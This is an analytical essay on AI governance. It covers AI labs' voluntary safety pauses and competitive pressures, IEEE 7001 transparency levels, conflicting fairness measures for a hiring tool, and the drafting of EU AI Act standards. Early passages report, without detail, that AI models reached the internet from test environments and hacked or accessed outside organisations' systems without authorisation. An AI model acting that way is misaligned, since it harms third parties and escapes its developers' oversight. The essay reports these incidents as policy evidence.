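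OpenAI says its August pause hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Of these cases, the pause comes closest to a company applying a published threshold when doing so hurt the company. It is not a clear example, because OpenAI acted after an embarrassing incident that might have forced it to stop anyway. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began to hack outside systems. If that report is right, the code had little effect until something had gone wrong.

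Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the main purpose was to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and says that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. But Anthropic had by then reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

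The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks the six-week delay will change little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects the group's model slightly understates the effect. The estimate is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

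Lifland expects more from another Anthropic measure, a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. He estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research. Anthropic has so far adopted the wait only as an experiment.

Lifland and Amodei are measuring different things. A company can lose customers because of a six-week delay that barely affects when anyone builds a dangerous system. The delay could also be worthwhile if it made the model's weights much harder to steal, a benefit that Lifland's estimate of two to three days does not cover. But the estimate suggests that outsiders should not judge how much a pause improves safety by how much it costs the company.

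Nine months after it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, Anthropic delayed its training. The delay is good evidence that the company will make some sacrifices for safety, but poor evidence that its code made it do so. The promise no longer applies, so Amodei or his successor could decide not to delay next time without breaking it.

### Broken promises or honest revisions

Sceptics can say that the record is what the simple game predicts. Companies kept promises that were easy to keep, left harder ones vague, and withdrew two of the most demanding. Google and Anthropic both mentioned competition when they explained the withdrawals. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a safety pause that rival companies would take together. Siddiqui (2026), who reported this in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that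 agreement might be hard to reach. Altman would have less need for his rivals' agreement if a company could pause alone without falling behind.

Defenders can reply that a company should publicly revise its code as it learns more. All 12 policies that METR studied provide for updates. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, so anyone can compare them. A company that knew a rule was wrong and kept it to avoid criticism would be less honest than one that changed it and explained why. When OpenAI paused training in August, it tightened its controls and began to rewrite its safety policy, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), and few people would call that rewrite a broken promise.

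The reason for a revision helps to distinguish learning from backing out of a commitment. If Anthropic had dropped a safeguard because it found that models could not do what it had feared, that would have been ordinary learning. Its main argument was instead that other developers would not stop. That was already possible in 2023, and a promise to pause was useful largely because competitors might carry on. If a company can withdraw such a promise once it becomes hard to keep, outsiders can learn from it what the company currently intends but get little assurance about what the company will do.

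The defenders are right about openness, however. Because Google and Anthropic announced their changes, employees could object and legislators could see which promises they might need to put into law. If the companies had kept the old wording and ignored it, outsiders might not have found out for years. The record gives good reason not to rely on voluntary codes when keeping a promise would make a company lose its lead, though it does not show that such codes always fail under competition.

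### Company leaders who ask for legislation

The American government still relies mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026, while OpenAI's pause was in force, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes four layers of checks: controls on the models, an internal team that tests those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

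The accord improves on the 2023 commitments because it calls for an auditor from outside the company. But that auditor reports to the company's own board, and the accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Amodei signed it but said it was only a start.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for companies and democratic governments to slow AI development together. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei announced Anthropic's own delay alongside a call for new rules. His proposed law would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would place independent evaluators inside companies with roughly the same access as employees. It would let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.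 A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

In a September 2026 policy statement, OpenAI said it would work with other leading developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. It also said it would advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

Critics have accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect Anthropic from competition, and a company can ask for a law it expects will not pass. But in the simple game, companies also have an honest reason to ask for a law. Each would rather earn 3 under a rule that binds both than 2 without one, even though each would break a voluntary code.

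An American law would not bind every rival, however. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland supports the proposed testing and embedded evaluators, but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. He believes the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down.

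## Whether a contested value can become a test

A law that makes companies accept outside testers, as Amodei proposes, also has to specify what the testers will check. This is difficult when the law or code calls for transparency or fairness, because people disagree about what these words require. A standards committee can try to avoid the disagreement by defining the value as something an assessor can observe or count.

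### Transparency in numbered levels

IEEE 7001-2021 turns transparency, a contested value, into a test. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain in *IEEE P7001* that they doubted any definition of transparency could win universal acceptance, so they wrote a workable one for the standard. Under their definition, a system is transparent if it or its designers give someone honest information about what caused the system's actions, in a form meaningful to that person.

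The standard has a separate scale for each of five groups because they need different information. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* lists the groups as users, the wider public, certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal proceedings. Each scale runs from 0 to 5, and for each level an assessor checks only whether the required feature is demonstrably present.

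*Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) sets out the levels for users. The right-hand column applies them to the care robot from the discussion of IEEE 7000.

| Level | What users get | Care robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no transparency | No usable instructions |
| 1 | Accessible information on general principles, with scenarios | A manual that explains what the robot does if its user falls |
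| 2 | Interactive training material | A simulation in which she can try out a fall or a missed dose |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done | She asks why it came into the bedroom, and it tells her |
| 4 | A brief explanation of what the system does in a given situation | She asks what it would do if she forgot her medicine |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user and the context | It explains itself as it works, more simply if she seems confused |

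Whoever specifies the product chooses the level on the scale. Winfield and colleagues recommend basing the choice on an ethical risk assessment, such as the one in BS 8611. In their example, a company designing a hospital cleaning robot sensibly chooses level 2 for users, because the robot has few behaviours and can signal them with lights and sounds. A system also complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups, so a care robot with a good manual and no data log would qualify. Winfield and colleagues consider a bare claim of compliance misleading and want companies to state the level for each group.

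A more serious omission is that the levels for users do not measure understanding, even though IEEE bases the standard on the principle that people should always be able to understand why and how a system behaved as it did. The robot could reach level 3 with a truthful answer that baffles its user, unless the assessor decides that the answer was not "meaningful" to her, a decision for which the scale provides little guidance.

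Schor and colleagues interviewed 22 designers, engineers and managers about the levels in late 2021, using a draft that differed little from the published text. Each considered one of levels 1 to 3 in a scenario from the standard, about either video moderation or credit scoring. Four thought the level was appropriate, eleven thought it was appropriate under certain conditions, and seven thought it was not. A software engineer with 30 years' experience said he could not tell whether he had provided "accessible information", because the text did not say who the users were or what they needed to know. The interviewees may have been unusually hard to satisfy, since most worked in small European companies and 18 of the 22 did not use standards when designing what users see. Winfield and colleagues would also answer that IEEE 7001 is an umbrella standard, and that more specific standards for cars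 or health care should supply the detail.

A higher level isn't always better for the user, either. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model, and they point out that a robot toy's explanations could reveal personal information about the child who owns it.

The scale for accident investigators works better. At level 2, the robot keeps a time-stamped log of what its sensors detected, what users told it to do and how it moved. Level 3 requires a log in a recognised format that includes the robot's main decisions, and level 4 adds the reasons for them. An engineer can check a log for each of these. The standard can be this specific because everyone agrees on what investigators need the information for. Winfield and colleagues report that they found it hard to decide what to require where they could not foresee the purpose of transparency.

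### One hiring tool, four measures of fairness

Fairness is harder to turn into a test, because reasonable ways of measuring it conflict. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for jobs, and a screening tool selects 100 of the men and 70 of the women. The selection rates are 50 and 35 per cent, so the women's rate is 0.70 of the men's. The tool fails the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb American regulators have long used, by which a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination.

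Now suppose that 120 of the men and 80 of the women are qualified, and that the tool selects 90 of those men and 60 of those women. A qualified applicant of either sex then has a 75 per cent chance of selection, so the same tool passes the test of equal opportunity, which the computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016.

The employer could correct the ratio to 0.80 by selecting ten more qualified women, but the tool would then select 87.5 per cent of qualified women and 75 per cent of qualified men, so it would fail the test of equal opportunity. Selecting ten more *unqualified* women would satisfy both tests, but few people would call that result fairer.

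The table compares the original tool with three alternatives. The "Equal error rates" tool selects five more unqualified women than the original did, so it selects qualified men and women at the same rate, and does the same for unqualified men and women. The last tool makes no mistakes.

| Measure | Original tool | Ten more qualified women | Equal error rates | Perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
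| Women's selection rate divided by men's | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Qualified applicants selected (men, women) | 75%, 75% | 75%, 87.5% | 75%, 75% | 100%, 100% |
| Unqualified applicants selected (men, women) | 12.5%, 8.3% | 12.5%, 8.3% | 12.5%, 12.5% | 0%, 0% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified (men, women) | 90%, 86% | 90%, 87.5% | 90%, 80% | 100%, 100% |

The perfect tool has the worst ratio, because it selects only the 120 qualified men and 80 qualified women. A less accurate tool that selected 75 per cent of the qualified applicants and 25 per cent of the unqualified ones in each group would choose 110 men and 90 women. It would pass the four-fifths rule at 0.82, but it would select 50 unqualified people, compared with 20 for the original tool.

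Researchers proved in 2016 and 2017 that some of these conflicts are unavoidable. They were responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. The program's maker replied, also correctly, that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

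The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why, and her result applies directly to the hiring tool. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of its qualified applicants whom the tool selects, and *f* the share of its unqualified applicants whom it selects. Among the people selected from that group, the share who are qualified is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In the column with equal error rates, *t* is 0.75 and *f* is 0.125 for both sexes, so only *p* differs. For men, *p* is 0.6 and the formula gives 0.45/0.50, or 90 per cent. For women, *p* is 0.4 and the formula gives 0.30/0.375, or 80 per cent. As long as the tool selects some qualified people, the two results can be equal only if the same share of each group is qualified or the tool never selects an unqualified applicant (*f* is zero). Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar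 theorem for tools that give people scores.

These theorems concern exact equality, but a standard could allow some tolerance. Suppose the employer drops the ten unqualified men and three of the qualified men from the original selection. The ratio rises to just over 0.80, and the tool selects 72.5 per cent of qualified men and 75 per cent of qualified women. A committee that tolerated a gap of three percentage points would pass this tool on both tests. But no woman would be better off, and three qualified men would have been rejected so that the tool could pass.

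Mathematics can show what is lost under each choice of measure, but somebody has to decide which measure matters most, and for whose sake. A qualified applicant has good reason to care about her chance of selection. A woman who gets the job may care more about the last row of the table, because colleagues may doubt her ability if they know that a smaller share of the selected women are qualified. People who think that fewer women are qualified because schools steered girls away from the subject have a reason to insist on the ratio, since a test of equal opportunity takes that history as given.

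Deciding who counts as "qualified" also requires judgement. Employers rarely find out how the people they rejected would have performed, so they rely on substitutes such as past managers' ratings. If 20 of the rejected women recorded as unqualified could do the job, the tool selected 60 of 100 qualified women, or 60 per cent rather than 75. Calculating the ratio of selection rates does not require this information, which is one reason regulators found it convenient.

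### The four-fifths rule in law

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. A ratio below 0.80 generally led the agencies to expect the employer to show that the hiring method was related to the job, but it did not make the method illegal. The guidelines also allowed for statistical evidence. If 20 men and 20 women apply and the employer selects ten men and seven women, the ratio is 0.70, but the difference could easily be chance. If 200 of each apply and the employer selects 100 men and 80 women, the ratio passes at 0.80, but a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in twenty.

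The guidelines may soon be withdrawn. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that its interpretations of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination, were unconstitutional, including those in the guidelines. The guidelines remained in the federal code after the opinion, according to Mondaq, but OPM, the federal personnel office, then removed references to them from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC planned to rescind its part of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review, which notes that this would not affect other agencies' use of them. By October the plan had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

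Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers would still be liable for disparate impact if the guidelines were rescinded. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group. Congress wrote that liability into Title VII in 1991, and the Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts. The guidelines were themselves a kind of soft law, because Title VII lets the EEOC make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Without them, an employer could still lose a lawsuit over a ratio of 0.70, but would have less official guidance on which ratios are likely to cause trouble.

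The rule also fits badly with other countries' laws. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts about AI standards, mainly those on fairness. One said that a standard based on the four-fifths rule would be illegal to deploy in the United Kingdom. British equality law has no ratio above which an employer is safe, so even a gap smaller than a fifth can be unlawful if the employer cannot justify the practice that causes it. An employer who chose less qualified women to improve the ratio would generally be discriminating against men. An international standard could include calculating the ratio, but companies could hardly rely on 0.80 being enough to comply with the law in every country.

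### The European drafts

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate steps against them, but the Act does not specify a measure of fairness. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail.

The European Commission plans to judge those standards with a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard's wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible and demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company. The standard should also avoid interpreting the law.

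The cylinder for testing toys easily meets all of these criteria, but for bias the criteria conflict. To write a reproducible test for the hiring tool, the committee would have to choose a measure and a passing figure, which would come close to interpreting what discrimination law forbids. If it left the choice to the provider, one assessor could pass the tool for equal opportunity and another could fail it for its ratio, even though both followed the standard correctly.

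The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found faults mainly in the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards worked together, and their structure and scope. For example, a draft on bias that told a provider to use "suitable metrics" would not be detailed enough for an inspector to apply. The standards also have to fit together because bias in the data is a risk that the provider must manage, and a company could not easily satisfy two documents that treated the same bias differently.

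The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 partly because it found fundamental differences between how the international standard and the Act understand "risk". ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the objectives are the organisation's own. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and focuses on harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

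Suppose the hiring tool wrongly rejects a few dozen disabled applicants a year, who never learn why and never complain. A company that considered only its own objectives could rate this a small risk, since it is unlikely to be sued or get bad publicity. Under the Act the risk is serious, because the applicants lose the jobs whether or not anyone sues. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has to assess its systems' impact on people and may well make non-discrimination one of its objectives, but the Act does not let the company decide how much that impact should count.

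By October 2026, only EN 18286, which deals with a provider's management procedures, had completed the process that leads to citation. The draft standards on bias (prEN 18283) and risk management (prEN 18228) had not. This order would make sense if experts find it easier to agree on how a company should organise its work than on how much bias is too much, though chance may also have played a part.

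International committees have partly avoided the problem. Roberts and Ziosi note that a 2021 ISO/IEC report, TR 24027, treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness. This makes bias much easier to discuss in technical terms. But if the committee applied this approach strictly to the hiring example, it would favour the perfect tool and disregard the ratio of 0.67, so it would still be taking a side.

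Language models make measurement harder still. Roberts and Ziosi explain that most existing methods were designed for systems that sort people or things into categories, whereas a language model produces text. If a recruiter asks a chatbot to summarise 400 CVs and then makes the selection herself, the chatbot has no selection rate. Someone would have to define "equally favourable" and then judge whether the summaries described equally qualified men and women in equally favourable terms.

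### New York's published ratio

Under New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, an employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to screen applicants for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. The employer must also publish the selection rates and ratios for sex and for race or ethnicity, and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer in the example could publish its 0.70 and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

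Publication might still do some good. Applicants could avoid the employer, journalists could write about it, and lawyers could use the figure in a discrimination case. But these risks also give employers a reason not to publish. Lucas Wright and colleagues reported in 2024 that 155 students had checked 391 employers for the required information and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is influential enough to be covered, and doesn't have to publish anything if it decides the tool is not.

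The city has done little to find out, relying mostly on complaints. Applicants who do not know that a tool rejected them are unlikely to complain. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the responsible department had received two complaints in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17.

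The ratio can also mislead those who do see it. An applicant comparing employers would prefer one that published 0.80 to one that published 0.67, even if the second had the perfect tool. An employer can also raise its ratio without treating anyone better. If it worded its advertisement so that 25 of the unqualified women did not apply, it would select 70 of 175 women, or 40 per cent, and its ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.80. The tool would still select exactly the same people, so none of the remaining women would have a better chance than before.

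Local Law 144 thus gives little reason to rely on measurement alone. But it is not a fair test of disclosure in general, because it requires only a narrow set of figures, lets employers judge whether they are covered, and has had little enforcement.

### Thresholds, disclosure or procedure

Legislators could set the threshold themselves. They do this for drunk driving, although no particular blood alcohol level separates safe drivers from dangerous ones. A driver knows the limit, a police officer can measure it, and voters who think it is wrong can ask their representatives to change it. A threshold set by statute would also be harder to withdraw than the four-fifths rule, which a federal agency can rescind.

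But a legislature that set a ratio for hiring would be choosing the measure as well as the number, and the right choice may differ between a warehouse and a hospital. A fixed pass mark also invites manipulation, as the smaller pool of applicants illustrates. Using the threshold as a trigger is more promising. Below it, the employer would have to justify the tool, as under the American guidelines, and could point to the equal 75 per cent rates among qualified applicants. Above it, applicants could still prove discrimination. In either case, a judge could consider the rest of the evidence.

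In a 2024 article, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (who wrote the comparison with medical ethics) propose "ethical disclosure by default" as a different answer for the AI Act. Standards would specify a minimum set of tests, documents and public reports, so that people closer to the decision can judge whether a system is acceptable where they plan to use it. They argue that standards bodies should not settle hard ethical questions themselves or simply write down what most people in the field already agree on. The consensus may be wrong, and where there is none, developers would end up making the decision.

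For the hiring tool, such a standard could require the provider to report all four rows of the table and how it decided who was qualified. An employer that most wanted to avoid missing good applicants could then choose differently from one trying to recruit more women. The committee would still have to decide which figures to include, but it could include several without ranking them, which is a much smaller ethical commitment than choosing a pass mark.

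The proposal's weakness is that the people closest to the decision may be the employer's own managers, who have an interest in choosing the cheapest tool. Disclosure works better if the figures reach someone who can refuse the tool. In Germany, a works council elected by employees must approve a company's guidelines for selecting staff, including any drawn up with the help of AI. A council that saw the four rows could insist on a different tool, while a rejected applicant in New York who finds a ratio on a website can do much less.

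Roberts and Ziosi would limit formal standards mainly to procedure. They think bodies such as ISO are good at building broad agreement on management practices and on problems that experts already understand well. But these bodies work too slowly to produce detailed tests for models that change every few months. Roberts and Ziosi therefore want them to work with faster-moving organisations, such as government AI safety institutes and MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks. The formal standard would specify when and how a company should evaluate its model, with the benchmark as the test.

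This division of labour makes sense for questions such as whether a model resists a new kind of attack. It makes less sense for fairness, because whoever writes the benchmark has to choose how to measure fairness, and a consortium can do so with fewer formal safeguards than a standards body. Moving the choice to a more technical document makes it faster to revise but easier for everyone else to overlook.

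A procedural standard could still improve how employers choose a measure of fairness. It could require them to record which measure they used, which ones they rejected and why, and who approved the decision. An employer that calculated all four rows and published only the most flattering one would have to leave evidence of doing so. That evidence would help a rejected applicant only if a court or regulator could demand it and the law gave her a claim it could support.

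## Who may decide the values in a standard

The experts of JTC 21, which belongs to two private standards bodies, will choose whichever measure of fairness the European standard on bias adopts. Before the AI Act, the EU relied on such bodies' standards mostly for product safety. The Act also uses them to apply rules on fundamental rights. The European Commission (2025) conceded in answers to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that this "might appear as a new challenge".

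Safety standards involve value judgements too. A slightly wider test cylinder for toys would protect a few more toddlers and rule out a few more toys, and somebody had to choose the width. But everyone involved agreed that choking was the harm to prevent, whereas people disagree about what the harm is in the case of fairness. The Act also requires a provider to reduce the risks of its system until what remains is "acceptable". An engineer can estimate how many disabled applicants a hiring tool will wrongly reject, but her training does not equip her to decide how many are acceptable.

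### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Under their code of conduct, participants who repeat what they heard in a meeting must not identify other participants or their employers without consent. Anyone who wants to know who writes the standards therefore has to find out indirectly.

Researchers for Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (January 2025) searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. They added some people described as members in others' posts or in conference biographies, which brought the total to 143 names.

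| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies made up 55 per cent of the members identified. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm everyone's membership, and the Commission told it that more than 200 experts took part, so its list missed over a quarter of the committee. It saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention their role online, but a consultant who hopes to sell advice on the AI Act has much more reason to advertise a seat on the committee than a civil servant does.

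The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, according to a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. The Commission gave no response rate and no separate figures for the four groups. Outsiders cannot check the results because they are on a platform that requires a login. Two months before the questionnaire, the Commission had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

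The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants alongside companies because it is often unclear whose interests a consultant represents. In a questionnaire, a self-employed consultant could reasonably tick "independent". If only seven of the 24 consultants did so, and the 29 "others" counted as public authorities or something similar, companies and their consultants would fall from 78 of the 143 people to 71, just under half.

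The committee may also have changed between the two counts, and it has kept changing since. The European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) recorded more than 160 participants at a plenary meeting in May 2025, and by November ETUC reported about 200, from 22 European countries. The Commission's "more than half" is compatible with a civil society share as low as 9 per cent, because the Commission counted campaigners together with officials and professors.

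A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. National standards bodies vote on drafts, but the consumer, trade union, environmental and small-business organisations that the EU funds to take part have no vote. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch committees on AI, and that civil society had two of the 89 places in Britain. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. One anonymous expert recalled that people from seven countries who supported very similar opinions turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although the head of a delegation must present the position its members have agreed on.

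Few people write the text of a standard. An officer of one national committee estimated that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the text, so a well-prepared critic can make a difference. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group for the risk management and quality management standards. ANEC has experts in every working group. Several of the civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights.

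According to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee, large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor on the subject. JTC 21 instead agreed to go through the document line by line and depart from it where European law required. On this account, the companies lost the argument, but it took more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay.

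### Two court rulings

The argument over JTC 21's membership matters more because of two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In the first case, James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed stone from Irish Asphalt, and the building cracked. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can make a foundation swell, and the builder sued. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the European standard for this kind of stone, which it could do only if the standard was EU law.

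In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. A private body had written the standard in this case, but the Commission had requested it and published its reference, and following it had legal effects. The Court added that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". It also held that the presumption of conformity did not settle whether the builder had received stone of the quality it was entitled to under its contract. By the same reasoning, a company that follows an AI standard could probably still lose a case under another law.

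If standards are part of the law, people need to be able to read them, but standards bodies claim copyright in their standards and sell them. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people cannot otherwise know what the law requires of them or of the companies they deal with.

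The judgment concerned finished standards. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) points out that the Court took no position on documents from the drafting process. The Commission holds that a draft has no legal effect until it cites the standard in the Official Journal, so the public has no corresponding right to see drafts, minutes or lists of participants. On this reading, the public can now ask for EN 18286, cited in October 2026, but not for the minutes that would show who argued for its wording.

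### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission replied in August that it had no such documents and that the committee's platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

By then the campaign group had complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In its July 2025 complaint, the group asked the Commission to introduce rules like those for its own expert groups. The experts' affiliations and the minutes would be public, consultants would have to name the clients they represented, and the Commission would do more to balance the interests on the committee.

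Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry in September. In her letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that JTC 21 would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the content of standards or for how the standards bodies produced them. Anjinho thought this position was hard to reconcile with the Court's judgments.

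In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process and check the result, and said its earlier statement had concerned only the drafting. CEN and CENELEC have to report to it every six months, including on how they have helped small companies and civil society take part. But the Commission refused to apply the rules for expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. That requirement would exclude every company that makes AI systems and deprive the committee of much of its expertise. Publishing the membership or the documents might also affect the standards bodies' business model.

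The point about conflicts of interest is a good reason not to copy the rules wholesale, but it doesn't justify keeping the membership secret, since the committee could include Microsoft's experts and identify them. The business model is a stronger reason to withhold documents than names. A standards body that gave away its final drafts might sell fewer standards, but listing experts and their employers would not reduce CEN and CENELEC's sales. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, publishes its drafts and mailing lists, but it does not depend on selling the finished texts.

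Publishing the names of the people involved would not guarantee equal access, however. The EU announced the chairs for drafting the Code of Practice for general-purpose models and published a first draft in November 2024. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the companies that make the models still met the chairs in workshops closed to other participants.

In April 2026 Anjinho wrote that the Commission had clarified how it monitored the committee and involved civil society. She was not yet satisfied about transparency, and asked her staff to meet Commission officials to discuss whether the Commission could legally require more of it.

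The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions for doing so. The headline of the Ombudsman's announcement two days later mentioned the request for more transparency but left out the finding in the Commission's favour.

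The Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, and she has no power over CEN or CENELEC. Her inquiry also could not settle whether the EU should have given this work to a private committee, because the legislature made that decision. Legislators may soon have a chance to reconsider it. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012.

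### Experts and elected legislators

Defenders of expert-led standards can point out that elected politicians have made the main value choices. The European Parliament and the member states decided that hiring tools are high-risk and that their data must be sufficiently representative, and other laws forbid discrimination. The standards committee only works out how a company can show compliance. A standard cannot permit what the law forbids, and companies may comply in other ways. The Commission can refuse to cite a poor standard, and Parliament or a member state can object to one it has cited.

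Defenders also have reason to doubt that anyone else would do better. Most people who know how hiring tools fail have built one, and most of them work for companies. If officials wrote the details themselves, they would have to consult the same people, and lobbyists would approach them as they did the legislators who wrote the Act. On a standards committee, a company at least has to argue its case in front of competitors and critics. If some of them continue to object on an important point, there is no consensus.

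Critics outside the committee can comment during the public enquiry, and the EU pays some organisations to take part. On average, it gives ANEC €1.37 million a year, the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000 in operating grants, while Small Business Standards has received €1.65 million in project grants. This money has to cover all their work on standards, of which AI is a small part. ECOS mostly just monitors the AI drafts. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting members' comments while taking part in meetings was a full-time job.

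Critics can object to experts deciding the values in a standard even if they accept that the experts know more about AI than legislators do, because knowing a tool's error rate does not give anyone the authority to decide what rate is acceptable. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, finds that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret what fundamental rights require. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the European consumer organisation BEUC proposes that the EU should never use standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights, and that its laws should be detailed enough to leave standards bodies little room for interpretation.

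The safeguards that defenders rely on are also weakest where the law is vague. Suppose one draft allows a gap of two percentage points between the tool's error rates for men and women, and another allows a gap of ten. If both could count as "appropriate" under the Act, Parliament has no ground to object to either, so the committee's choice stands. A woman whom the tool rejects because of that choice cannot vote the committee out, or even find out who argued for the larger gap. Even if a regulator takes up her case, the presumption of conformity favours the company.

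Defenders have no good answer to this objection when a standard sets thresholds or chooses between measures of fairness. They have a much better answer for most of EN 18286, because few voters have views on details such as how a company should number its test records. But BEUC's distinction between values and technical detail would be hard to apply in practice. For example, the format of a log seems technical, but it may determine whether a rejected applicant can prove what happened to her.

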